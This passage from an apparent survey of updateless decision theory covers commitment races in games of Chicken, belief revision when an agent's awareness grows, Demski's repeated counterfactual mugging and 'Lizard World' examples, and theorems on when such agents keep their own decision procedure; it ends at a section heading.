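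The argument assumes that choosing an action now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to think the action is worth if it waits to decide. Diffractor calls this assumption dubious. It is false when an opponent can see an early commitment but isn't clever enough to foresee what the agent would decide after thinking. If Alice throws out her steering wheel now, this kind of opponent will swerve, and daring is worth 0. If she waits and he dares, her later self will value daring at −10. The assumption also fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge the consequences of its actions. The argument for patience therefore doesn't cover a standard commitment race.

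In UDT1.01, the agent uses different beliefs for different effects of an action. It judges ordinary consequences by its present beliefs. For effects that depend on a prediction about what it would do in another case, it uses the beliefs of its most recent past self that could still have made a commitment and didn't yet know how things would turn out. In the mugging with pi, that self is the agent just before it learned the digit. An earlier self would have preferred to learn more before committing, and a later one would treat the digit as settled. The stopping point can therefore differ between decisions, so the agent doesn't need a single *f* for all of them.

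The algorithm also corrects for cases where the past self expected its later self to overlook the special value of committing early. None of these considerations is absolute. For example, an agent that made a promise with one life at stake may break it after finding that keeping it would endanger the whole world.

Diffractor was still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self, and was worried by how strong the assumptions had to be to show that the algorithm is optimal. Diffractor also could not make the algorithm work with beliefs supplied by a logical inductor. The series was meant to have ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its index lists only five.

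## What should an agent do when it discovers a possibility its prior left out?

In every case so far, the agent could name what it was unsure about. The digit was odd or even, and the driver was responsive or stubborn. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. They worry that an agent in a commitment race will bind itself before it has thought of everything that matters, such as a view of fairness that the other side holds.

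### Being unsure and being unaware

If Alice thinks that 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn, she is unsure whether the next one will be. But if she has never imagined a stubborn driver, she is *unaware* of them and gives them no probability, not even zero. *Awareness growth* means coming to conceive of a possibility that the prior did not contain. It can happen during a game, as when a board game player discovers a rule she didn't know existed.

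Conditionalization can't handle a newly discovered possibility, because it only shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has. If Alice's only hypothesis is that drivers are responsive, she gives it a probability of 1, and conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1. She would therefore keep giving stubborn drivers a probability of 0, however many of them she met.

The agent can't plan for this discovery either. A policy covers the observations she can foresee, but Pettigrew (2022) points out in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* that nobody can plan a response to a specific new idea without already having it. Steele and Stefansson (2021) likewise say in *Beyond Uncertainty* that awareness growth takes an agent by surprise.

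One commenter on the proposal by Macé and colleagues objected that if Alice suspects her picture of other drivers is incomplete, her prior should already reflect this. A defender agreed that she should give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that there are kinds of driver she hasn't thought of, and that this might stop her from making a bad commitment. But it is hard to estimate how a policy would do against drivers she can't describe. Suppose she gives the catch-all 8 per cent and guesses that if she always dares, she will crash with every such driver. Always daring is then worth −0.8, so she still prefers it to yielding, which is worth −1. When she later thinks of stubborn drivers and decides they deserve far more than 8 per cent, she still has to choose between her old plan and a new one.

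### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and sticks to its current plan. This keeps it consistent over time, but if its prior left out something important, it may carry out a plan it would never have chosen had it known all the possibilities. Sometimes it can't carry out the plan at all. For example, a player may discover a rule that forbids the move she planned, when her plan doesn't specify another. Macé and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem, because the agent could reconsider only in those cases, or follow the permitted policy closest to its old one.

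An *open-minded* agent revises its prior and then reconsiders its policy. Macé and colleagues use "time 0" for the moment whose beliefs the agent used when it became updateless. An agent has *open-minded priors* if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at time 0 over all the possibilities it can now conceive of. Under their main rule, ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, the agent then follows the policy that is best by this new prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. (Demski has since used the term "open-minded" for updateless agents too.) Meacham's paper on binding contains a similar idea, that an agent should act on the plan that is best by its initial beliefs, but it doesn't discuss awareness growth.

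Revising the prior is different from updating on evidence. Seeing the other driver dare may give Alice the idea of a stubborn driver, but she then asks how common she should have thought such drivers were before anyone moved. If she decides on 5 per cent, always daring is still her best policy, so she dares and crashes. Schwarz's objection to daring at this point therefore applies to an open-minded agent too.

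### A driver Alice has not imagined

Macé and colleagues apply the rule to the same game of Chicken against a predictor. At the start, Alice believes that every predictor is responsive, so she plans always to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. If he dares, she is surprised. They assume that she then thinks of stubborn drivers, though she might instead have doubted what she saw. The predictor knows about both kinds of driver all along.

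In this version of the game, Alice's history includes what she has thought of as well as what she has seen. She has three possible histories:

- He swerves, and she has thought only of responsive drivers.
- He dares, and she has thought only of responsive drivers.
- He dares, and she has thought of both kinds.

She never actually reaches the second history, because his daring makes her think of stubborn drivers. It is still part of the game she pictures at the start, when she can imagine him daring but can't yet conceive of stubborn drivers.

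A policy gives her a move for each history. Her original plan was to dare in the first two, so she only has to choose her move in the third. Her policy can be either to always dare or to swerve once she is aware of stubborn drivers.

To choose, she needs a prior over the two kinds. Macé and colleagues first suppose that she uses the principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly over the hypotheses, though they call this unrealistic. She might more plausibly think about the evolutionary processes that could have shaped the other drivers and what share of stubborn ones these would produce. With an even prior, the two policies are worth:

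Always dare: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5

Swerve once aware: ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−1) = −1

She therefore swerves, as she would with any prior that puts stubborn drivers above the earlier threshold of 1/10.

But a responsive predictor foresees her policy, including what she will do after her awareness grows. If he expects her to dare in all three histories, he swerves, and she never thinks of stubborn drivers. If he expects her to swerve once she is aware of them, he dares even though he isn't stubborn, because he knows that daring will make her think of stubborn drivers and swerve. She then gets −1 against him, when she would have got 0 by always daring.

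### Why Alice can't be both optimal and unexploitable

Here are Alice's two policies again, with the result against each kind of predictor:

| Alice's policy | Responsive predictor | Stubborn predictor | Ex ante value with an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve once aware | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable through awareness growth if, for some prior and some kind of opponent, the opponent's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policy the agent then thinks best does strictly worse against that opponent than the one it thought best before. The agent evaluates both policies with its new beliefs. Alice is exploitable in this sense because, against a responsive predictor, her new policy gives her −1 and her old one would have given her 0.

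Alice could avoid this by being closed-minded, but then she would crash into every stubborn driver she met in any game. Macé and colleagues also define a less drastic rule, *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*. An agent that follows it revises its policy as the ex ante optimal agent would, unless the revision would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. Alice's revision would make her exploitable, so under this rule she keeps daring, which she now values at −5.

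No policy in this game is both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, because Alice must swerve in the third history to be optimal and dare there to be unexploitable. If she had decided that only 5 per cent of drivers were stubborn, always daring would have been both. The conflict appears when an opponent gains by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's change of policy hurts the agent against that opponent but is still best on average over everything the agent might have faced.

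Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal rule and think the other rule gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice swerves once she is aware, she loses 1 against a responsive driver and saves 9 against a stubborn one, and she now thinks she was equally likely to meet either. If she endorses that prior and rejects any policy it ranks lower, she has to accept that some drivers will take advantage of her.

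If Alice had known about stubborn drivers from the start and given them the same probability, she would have planned to yield to anyone who dared, and the responsive drivers would still have dared. So her open-mindedness isn't really what lets them do this, and she is no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start.

This defence depends on the new prior being reasonable. Suppose only 2 per cent of drivers are actually stubborn. A closed-minded Alice who always dares gets −0.2 on average, while an open-minded Alice with an even prior gets −1 against every driver. The open-minded Alice does worse because she gives too much weight to a real possibility that the closed-minded Alice missed.

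### Where does the new prior come from?

Macé and colleagues don't say how the agent should set its new prior. They would like the agent to have general principles for any list of possibilities, such as indifference or a preference for simple hypotheses, but they expect that applying them will often take too much computation.

Another weakness of indifference is that the probabilities it gives depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. If Alice thinks of pride, failed brakes and a solemn vow as three separate reasons why a driver might always dare, she has three hypotheses about stubborn drivers and one about responsive drivers, so she gives stubborn drivers a probability of 3/4. If she instead divides the responsive drivers into ten types and groups the stubborn ones together, stubborn drivers get 1/11, and she carries on daring. A driver who could choose which distinctions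 to bring to her attention could therefore choose what she does.

Philosophers and economists have looked for a rule that ties new beliefs more closely to old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of someone wondering what film a cinema will show. She knows it could be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If she realizes that the language could be easy or difficult, she splits possibilities she already had, which is called refinement. If she realizes that the film could be a drama, she adds a new possibility alongside the old ones, which is called expansion. Alice's discovery of stubborn drivers is an expansion.

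The best-known rule for both cases is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is the agent's probability before its awareness grows, and P⁺ is its probability afterwards. If the film-goer thought a German film twice as likely as a French one, she should still think so after she remembers that dramas exist. The rule resembles conditionalization, which also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two hypotheses that each imply the evidence.

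Even if the rule is right, it doesn't help Alice much. Suppose she believed that 60 per cent of drivers were responsive locals and 40 per cent were responsive visitors. If she now gives stubborn drivers probability *p*, the rule requires her to give the other two groups 0.6(1 − *p*) and 0.4(1 − *p*). Of these numbers, only *p* affects whether she should dare, and the rule doesn't determine it.

### Counterexamples to keeping the ratios

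The rule also seems wrong in some cases. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) imagines a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a probability of one half to the singer being the landlord and one half to the singer being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, she also assigns one half to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be a second tenant.

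"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal probabilities, so reverse Bayesianism requires them to stay equal. But the second statement is also true if the other tenant is singing, so the guest must assign zero probability to his being the singer, even though she is now aware of him.

Steele and Stefánsson suggested a restricted rule that preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities only if the new one has no bearing on how they compare. This works well in the flat example. The guest must still find Bob and the landlord equally likely, but she can assign a probability of one third to each of them and to the second tenant.

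Mahtani replies with a case of the same form. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of one half each. You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The restricted rule applies to heads and the lion as it did to the landlord and Bob, so their probabilities must stay equal, and any probability you give to Stonehenge lowers them both. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at one half, and Stonehenge's probability should come from the lion alone.

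The two cases differ only in what the person already takes for granted about tenants and coins. Mahtani concludes that a model of awareness growth must include a person's dispositional attitudes, roughly how the person was already disposed to regard possibilities that had not occurred to them. For Alice, this might mean that her estimate of how common stubborn drivers are should depend on her general views about people as well as her explicit hypotheses about drivers.

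Steele and Stefánsson don't think rationality always requires an agent to preserve ratios, because a new idea can affect how old possibilities compare. Suppose the film-goer thinks that French films are usually harder to follow than German ones, and that this cinema tries to please people who are still learning the languages. Once she considers difficulty, she has a reason to find a French film less likely than before. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth replaces the whole space of possibilities and can change how an agent understands its existing propositions. If so, there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that the new idea affects and those it doesn't.

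Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates awareness growth into two stages. First, what the agent is aware of changes, and then the agent extends its beliefs to cover the change. Roussos takes Mahtani's cases to show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that awareness growth consists in getting better at telling possibilities apart, so orthodox Bayesianism can handle it after all.

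### How little the old beliefs settle

Pettigrew takes six standard arguments for conditionalization, which all support the same response to new evidence, and adapts them to awareness growth. The adapted arguments support three different norms.

Two of the arguments rely on identifying the plan for revising beliefs that has the highest expected value. An agent can't calculate this because it has no probabilities for the specific ways its awareness might grow, so the arguments don't rule out any response.

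Another two require the agent's present beliefs to be a weighted average of the beliefs it might move to. This rules out very little, though it sounds stricter, because if we judge only the change the agent actually made, we can nearly always imagine another that would balance it. Suppose someone thinks a friend's politics are equally likely to be left-wing or right-wing. She may become 90 per cent confident that they are left-wing when she hears of a new distinction among left-wing views, as long as she would have dropped to 10 per cent on hearing of one among right-wing views.

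The remaining arguments use her old beliefs to determine what her new ones should be. In cases of refinement, they imply that she should keep her old probabilities exactly, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict. Someone who gave a probability of one third each to her friend being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative might reasonably give a quarter to each of four possibilities after learning that there are two kinds of liberal. In cases of expansion such as Alice's, the old beliefs don't cover all the possibilities, so they can't determine what the new ones should be.

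Pettigrew adds that old beliefs have authority only while the agent still sees the world through them. Awareness growth often ends this, typically when the agent realises that it would have started with different beliefs if it had known about the new possibility. A similar thought leads an open-minded agent to rebuild its prior. But Macé and colleagues make rebuilding part of their rule, while Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when old beliefs must lose their authority.

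There is an argument for giving the new possibility some probability. If Alice remains certain that all drivers are responsive, she will pay $10 for a bet that returns $10 if the next driver is responsive and nothing if he is stubborn. She can't gain from this bet and might lose $10. Pettigrew describes a flaw of this kind as a reason to replace one's old beliefs. But Alice could fix this flaw by giving stubborn drivers a probability of 1 per cent, which would lead her to dare, or 50 per cent, which would lead her to swerve. Two open-minded agents with identical pasts could therefore make opposite choices without either being irrational.

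An agent that keeps accepting new hypotheses may also never settle on the truth. Macé and colleagues took the word "open-minded" from a theory by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that lets Bayesian learners add hypotheses as they go. An ordinary Bayesian who has the true hypothesis on a countable list will almost surely converge on it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) showed in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that open-minded learners lose this guarantee, because they could face an endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far.

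Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data that came in before anyone proposed it. Open-minded priors provide some of the same protection. The other driver's daring prompted the hypothesis that he is stubborn, so it is no surprise that the hypothesis fits his daring perfectly. Alice sets her new prior as of time 0, so she doesn't count this fit in the hypothesis's favour.

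### Why an open-minded agent might close its mind

An agent that follows the open-minded rule today may later prefer to commit to a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if at least one of three things were true. Open-mindedness might take more computation, since the agent has to rebuild its prior and compare policies again after each new idea. The agent might expect open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Or other agents might treat it differently if it were closed-minded, for instance because they could simulate a fixed policy more easily, which would make the policy a more effective commitment.

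A commitment race can easily supply the third reason. Suppose Alice already knows about stubborn drivers and thinks they make up 5 per cent of the total. She also suspects that responsive drivers will dare if they think they can surprise her with a new idea that makes her yield. If they all succeed, she gets −1 every time. If she commits now to always daring, and they know it, she expects an average of −0.5 under her present prior. She therefore has a reason to stop listening to new ideas, even though the next one might show her that 5 per cent is far too low.

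Macé and colleagues haven't worked this out formally. That would require modeling what an agent believes about its own beliefs after its awareness grows, which their framework doesn't include.

The framework also leaves out logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent first thinks of a mathematical statement while reading its proof, and the stranger from the mugging then asks for $100 because the statement is true. An open-minded agent should use the probability it ought to have given the statement before it knew of the proof. Nobody knows how to choose that number. A defender of the proposal pointed out that every theory that needs a prior over logical facts has this problem.

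An agent might also discover a better way of setting priors. Macé and colleagues say that a young agent's priors may be arbitrary, or follow from principles it would reject on reflection, and they want it to be able to revisit its commitments when it finds better principles. They admit that suitable principles may not exist, particularly for logical priors. They also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, judging its old commitments by its current values. Another commenter thought researchers should work on the questions about logic and priors first, because so much of the theory depends on them.

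### Does open-mindedness escape the trade-off?

Kokotajlo argued in discussion that the proposal leaves the commitment race in place. Agents can affect each other's priors by behaving in ways nobody had imagined. If a driver invents a new kind of vow never to swerve, an open-minded Alice who sees it will add such vows to her prior, perhaps with substantial probability, and may then decide she should have planned to give way to them. Drivers who foresee this have a reason to hurry to invent their own.

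The reply was that Alice would have given way to these drivers anyway if she had been fully aware from the start. Others can gain by telling her about a possibility only if she would have wanted to know about it when she made her plan. An agent that believes this no longer needs to avoid thinking for fear of weakening its position, because it wants to do what its more aware self would have chosen at time 0.

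Kokotajlo asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitation. Someone who gives in to threats will receive more of them, and it doesn't help her much that she would have chosen to give in if she had considered the matter earlier. He also doubted that awareness growth is separate from his original problem. An agent that never updates on its observations still has to build its hypotheses gradually by thinking, so others can race to influence the order in which it thinks of them.

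He did allow that an agent's reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than its ordinary beliefs. Once Alice has considered stubborn drivers and given them 5 per cent, another driver who dares in the usual way won't change her policy unless he shows her something new. An updateful Alice would yield every time. Open-mindedness therefore gives opponents fewer opportunities than updating does, though Kokotajlo wanted a more detailed argument about how many it removes.

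Soto, who sees open-mindedness as one group of commitments in his lattice, doesn't think it avoids the conflict between learning and strategic advantage. He thinks it identifies some partial commitments that look safe given current knowledge of game theory. Someone sympathetic to open-mindedness answered that if an agent knows of a specific way staying open-minded would harm it, and thinks this likely enough, the rule itself can require it to stop. If the agent knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good.

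The first half of this answer concedes a good deal, because drivers who invent new vows are a specific source of harm, and an agent that refuses to consider new possibilities to guard against them again relies on an early prior. The result of Macé and colleagues also supports Soto on the narrower question. When Alice's new prior assigns stubborn drivers a probability above 1/10, she can protect herself from them only by letting responsive drivers take 1 from her, and no version of the rule removes that choice. Macé and colleagues argue for open-mindedness because they think she should make the choice with the best prior she can now construct for time 0, instead of one that she knows left something out.

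## Can an updateless agent still learn what world it is in?

An open-minded agent rebuilds its prior when it thinks of something the prior left out. But a prior that leaves nothing out includes many worlds the agent doesn't live in. Demski argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that an agent following UDT may keep making choices for the sake of those worlds forever, however much it learns about its own.

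### A mugging repeated every week

Demski begins with a repeated counterfactual mugging. The coin lands heads, the stranger asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later the stranger asks for another $100 and explains that he is still using the same toss. He will ask again every week. If the coin had landed tails, he would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which he predicted that the agent would have paid on heads.

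Judged from before the toss, paying in any one week is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

This is as true in week 500 as in week 1. Paying for *n* weeks and then stopping is worth *n* × $4,950, so paying for one more week is always better. (Demski assumes every dollar matters equally to the agent, and the agent discounts later weeks enough to keep the total finite.) An agent that follows UDT therefore pays forever. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 and received nothing, and it knows it will never receive anything.

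If the stranger tossed a new coin each week, the same agent could expect to gain $495,000 over a hundred weeks, and it would see the benefits of its policy in its own life. With a single toss, the policy benefits the agent only in a world it has known from the start isn't real.

Demski expects that many people who would happily pay for the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the stranger used a digit of pi. One commenter disagreed and thought the case was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski later admitted that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and he relied more on a different example.

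### Lizard World

People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assume that the agent's prior matches the puzzle's description. A real agent would have existed for some time and gathered strong evidence that it was facing a mugging. UDT would recommend paying only if nothing else in the agent's prior gave it a strong enough reason to refuse. Demski thinks this condition is implausible for an agent with a broad prior.

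Suppose the agent's prior gave equal chances to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to choose updatefully in both worlds. They exempt choices about the reward they offer, since seeking it is itself updateless. The agent finds itself on Earth, where the stranger asks for $100.

In the original mugging, with its $1,000 reward, the policy of paying was worth $450. If the lizards give *R* dollars to those who would refuse, and the prior probability of Lizard World is *e*, the agent should refuse when

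e × R > (1 − e) × $450

With even odds, any reward above $450 is enough. If Lizard World has a prior probability of one in a million, the reward must be about $450 million. The agent may be completely sure that it is on Earth, but it still uses the prior value of *e* to choose its policy, so no evidence can stop the lizards' reward from influencing that choice.

An updateless agent can still learn plenty of other things. Demski and colleagues show that it responds to an observation just as an updateful agent would on the condition that its actions after that observation have almost no effect on how likely or how good the other branches are. Dai's urn example meets this condition because predicting the next ball after a red one doesn't affect the branches where the first ball was white. The lizards violate it by making the agent's actions on Earth matter elsewhere.

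One commenter objected that any Bayesian agent can have this problem. For example, an agent that thinks a god will probably reward it after death for never eating apples might avoid them all its life. Demski replied that an updateful agent can recover, because evidence can lower the probability it assigns to the god, and people can correct its estimates of what its acts are worth. Neither would reduce the prior weight of Lizard World, which is all that matters for UDT. A preference for simple hypotheses might not help much either, since a world of lizards who reward updateful policies everywhere may not be very complicated to describe.

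Another commenter pointed out that the prior should also contain worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward, so the rewards and punishments might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but still doubted that everything would cancel. He thought an agent with a broad prior not designed with this in mind would often be influenced more by other possible worlds than by what it knew about its own.

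In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski defends UDT against theories that always update, but considers its need for a prior a real disadvantage. Causal and evidential decision theory require only the beliefs an agent has when it chooses. UDT can find the best policy for a given problem only if someone also supplies the right prior for that problem. This disadvantage is easy to miss in puzzles, where the agent is assumed to understand its situation. Demski thinks a more realistic theory would have to show how the agent learns what its situation is.

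### Two conditions for learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, P₁ the beliefs it would have if it updated on everything it observed in the first week, P₂ the beliefs it would have if it updated on the first two weeks, and so on.

*Learning-UDT* requires that for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent must therefore eventually do what ordinary UDT recommends using P₀, and also what UDT would recommend if it started from P₁, P₂ or any later beliefs. This is possible only if the recommendations eventually agree.

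*Eventual Learning* requires the agent to follow UDT at each time *t* using the beliefs P₍g(t)₎ instead of its prior, where *g(t)* never decreases and has no upper limit. The agent can be slow to use what it observes, but it eventually takes every observation into account.

In the repeated mugging, the best policy under P₀ is to pay every week, but under P₁, which includes the fact that the coin landed heads, it is to refuse every week. No agent can do both, so none can satisfy Learning-UDT in this case. In effect, the condition rules out priors in which choices made in one world can go on being rewarded forever in another.

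An agent can satisfy Eventual Learning here by always acting on the beliefs it would have had ten weeks earlier. It pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000, and stops in week 11, when the beliefs it acts on first include the result of the toss. It also stops obeying the lizards ten weeks after it finds out that it lives on Earth. If the stranger tosses a new coin each week, the agent never stops paying, because it always acts on beliefs from before the latest toss.

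But Eventual Learning doesn't require a delay. A fully updateful agent satisfies it because *g(t)* = *t* rises without limit, and such an agent never pays in any mugging. Demski says that this agent also counts under Learning-UDT, although under the definition as written, this can be true only where its choices end up agreeing with its earlier beliefs. At the other extreme, an agent that took a thousand years to absorb each week's evidence would also satisfy Eventual Learning. The agent's behavior therefore depends almost entirely on how fast it learns, which neither condition specifies.

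Demski wants learning to be slow enough for the agent to find out that it should pay when the stranger uses new coins. A ten-week delay does this if the stranger asks for the money soon after each toss. If he announces the result but comes to collect eleven weeks later, the agent will refuse, so it will get no reward when the coin lands tails.

Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it. It remains an open problem whether a prior broad enough to learn from could lead standard UDT to satisfy these conditions and also handle muggings correctly.

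### Does learning give the agent a reason to stop learning?

In a dialogue in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an imaginary critic argues that an agent that updates, however slowly, has a reason to rewrite itself. In week 1, the agent with the ten-week delay can foresee that it will refuse to pay from week 11 on. By its week 1 beliefs, each refusal will lose it $4,950. If offered a device that would force it to keep paying, it would buy the device and stop learning about the coin.

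The other way to get learning is to keep UDT and allow only priors in which the links between worlds are limited. The critic replies that this requires an explanation of why such links are limited in reality, and that without one the agent is just deluding itself. Demski grants, at least for the sake of argument, that repeated muggings or lizards are possible in reality. He compares the restriction to a common assumption in research on learning. An agent can't rationally explore if any unfamiliar action might be fatal, so researchers often study worlds without such traps, although nobody thinks the real world has none.

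Demski answered the point about rewriting by suggesting that UDT might be no better. He knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would choose to keep following UDT, so its stability was only a conjecture. He suspected that an agent with a broad prior would be ignorant enough to rewrite itself anyway.

The critic also says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski thinks this overlooks that people are often unsure which prior they should have. He imagines designers who have narrowed the right prior for an AI down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They can't tell which is which, but the AI will be able to. The designers would surely want it to find out and act on the answer, instead of treating the candidates as equally likely forever.

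A commenter replied that ordinary UDT already handles this. In the commenter's example, one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs the agent $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The agent's best policy is to do the calculation and open the one with $100. Demski agreed that this works when each hypothesis concerns only its own world. It can fail if a hypothesis gives weight to what the agent does in worlds where that hypothesis is false.

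Another commenter thought the trade-off between learning and strategic advantage was unavoidable. Demski hoped for a compromise in which the agent pays the stranger a limited number of times. The commenter answered that this only divides the decisions into two groups, and that the agent still has to give up either learning or strategic advantage in each group.

### When does an agent keep its own decision theory?

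The following year, Demski and colleagues published several theorems of the kind that Demski had said were missing. They say that a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it. The theorems give conditions under which UDT tiles, though they call the theorems "mathematical sketches".

In the model, some of an agent's actions rewrite how it will respond to other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but rewrites nothing. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, or just pretend to. For any policy that involves rewriting, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it.

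The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes *Policy Fairness*, which means that the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it produces. Every policy that involves self-rewriting is then worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it. UDT 1.1 can choose the policy without self-rewriting, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

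Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since agents in some worlds could be punished just for keeping their decision theory. But Policy Fairness may exclude realistic cases. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay had argued that a decision to rewrite oneself and the later decision it replaces can be evidence about different things. If a person programs an AI to perform some action, that choice is evidence about what similar people do. If a vastly more capable version of the AI chooses the action itself a thousand years later, that choice is better evidence about what other such AIs do. An agent that treats its choices as evidence could therefore prefer one to the other, even if the outward behaviour is the same. Demski thought any proof would have to exclude such cases by assumption.

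Demski and colleagues don't find their simplest theorem very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. Powerful agents will have to do new thinking in new situations, and their earlier selves can't know what they will decide. UDT 1.0 is closer to this situation because it chooses one action at a time.

But UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, as it did in the copying game, and it can also get stuck with the worse of two coordinated policies. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *r* to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is 5*r* dollars for red and 10(1 − *r*) dollars for green, so it presses red whenever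 *r* is above 2/3. An agent stuck with red would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

One of the theorems rules this out by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. Together with Policy Fairness, this assumption implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because they assumed that it thinks well of its own decisions.

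Their main theorem replaces these assumptions with five others:

- Each act of rewriting changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force any further rewriting.
- Forcing a later action by rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then taking that action anyway.
- The agent expects at least as much from letting a later calculation pick the best action to go with its present one as from naming the best pair of actions now.
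- The later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair.
- The agent knows that it will use UDT 1.0 at the later point, though it needn't know which action UDT 1.0 will choose.

Under the first two assumptions, rewriting is the same as choosing two actions now, one for the present and one for later. The other three imply that the agent can expect to do at least as well by acting now and choosing the later action when the time comes, so it has no reason to rewrite anything.

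The third assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax it. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most some amount, rewriting can look better by at most that amount. This follows easily from the original proof. The note also claims that the error averages out to zero over time for suitable learning agents, but this needs further assumptions, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed the proof.

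These theorems answer part of the critic's challenge, but they don't show that a stable agent has a good prior. The agent judges every option by the prior it already has. If that prior includes Lizard World, the agent will keep refusing the stranger and see no reason to change. Policy Fairness doesn't exclude the lizards, because they reward the agent for what it would do, regardless of how its program works. Alice, who froze her beliefs when she thought 5 per cent of drivers were stubborn, could also satisfy the assumptions.

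The theorems also don't cover an agent whose early beliefs are poor because it has had little time to think. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that would benefit it. They suggest some conditions on its beliefs that might achieve this, but haven't proved that UDT would tile under those conditions. In *Coherent Care*, Demski is still looking for the next theorem.

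### What slow learning would do to a race

None of these works applies Eventual Learning to commitment races, but we can infer some consequences from the game of Chicken. In the earlier crash with Ben, Alice had frozen her beliefs, so she would have dared even if she had read his code.

Now suppose that Alice acts on the beliefs she would have had ten weeks earlier. If she reads Ben's code in week 1 and meets him in week 12, she acts on her week 2 beliefs, which include the fact that he will dare, so she swerves and gets −1 instead of −10. Her foolish commitment lapses without anyone having to correct her prior. If they meet in week 5, however, she acts on beliefs from before she read the code, so the commitment still holds.

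A responsive driver can take advantage of this. If they met in week 1, he would swerve, because he could see that Alice was going to dare. So he throws his steering wheel out of the window while she watches, and arranges to meet her in week 12. By then she treats the missing wheel as a settled fact and gives way. If every responsive driver can postpone the meeting, they will all dare, and she will get −1 every time, as she would if she were updateful. They also have a reason to bind themselves early, since her ten weeks begin only when she learns what they have done.

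Alice could protect herself with a longer delay if waiting lowers the other driver's payoff. Suppose he has the same payoffs as Alice, so he gains 1 if she swerves, and he loses 0.05 for each week he waits. He will wait ten weeks, because he loses only 0.5, but not twenty-five, because he would lose 1.25. With a delay of twenty-five weeks, however, Alice would still crash into Ben if they met at any time in the first six months. The right delay depends on how common drivers like Ben are and how patient the responsive ones are, and she has to choose it before learning either.

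By her original beliefs, she shouldn't let the commitment lapse. Always daring was worth −0.5 when she thought 5 per cent of drivers were stubborn, but this falls to −1 if responsive drivers can wait for the commitment to lapse. If she foresees this in week 1, she has a reason to rewrite herself so that she never learns from what drivers do.

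## Can bargaining between hypotheses correct a bad prior?

A delay in learning changes when an agent starts acting on its evidence, but until then the agent relies on its prior as heavily as before. Demski has also looked for a way to change how much weight each part of the prior gets. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* briefly sketches a suggestion by Garrabrant and Diffractor that an agent could choose its policy as if its hypotheses were bargaining with one another, instead of maximising expected utility under fixed odds. In November 2025, Demski's *Geometric UDT* turned this idea into a definite rule and presented it as a model of some of Macé and colleagues' ideas about open-mindedness.

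### How the bargain works

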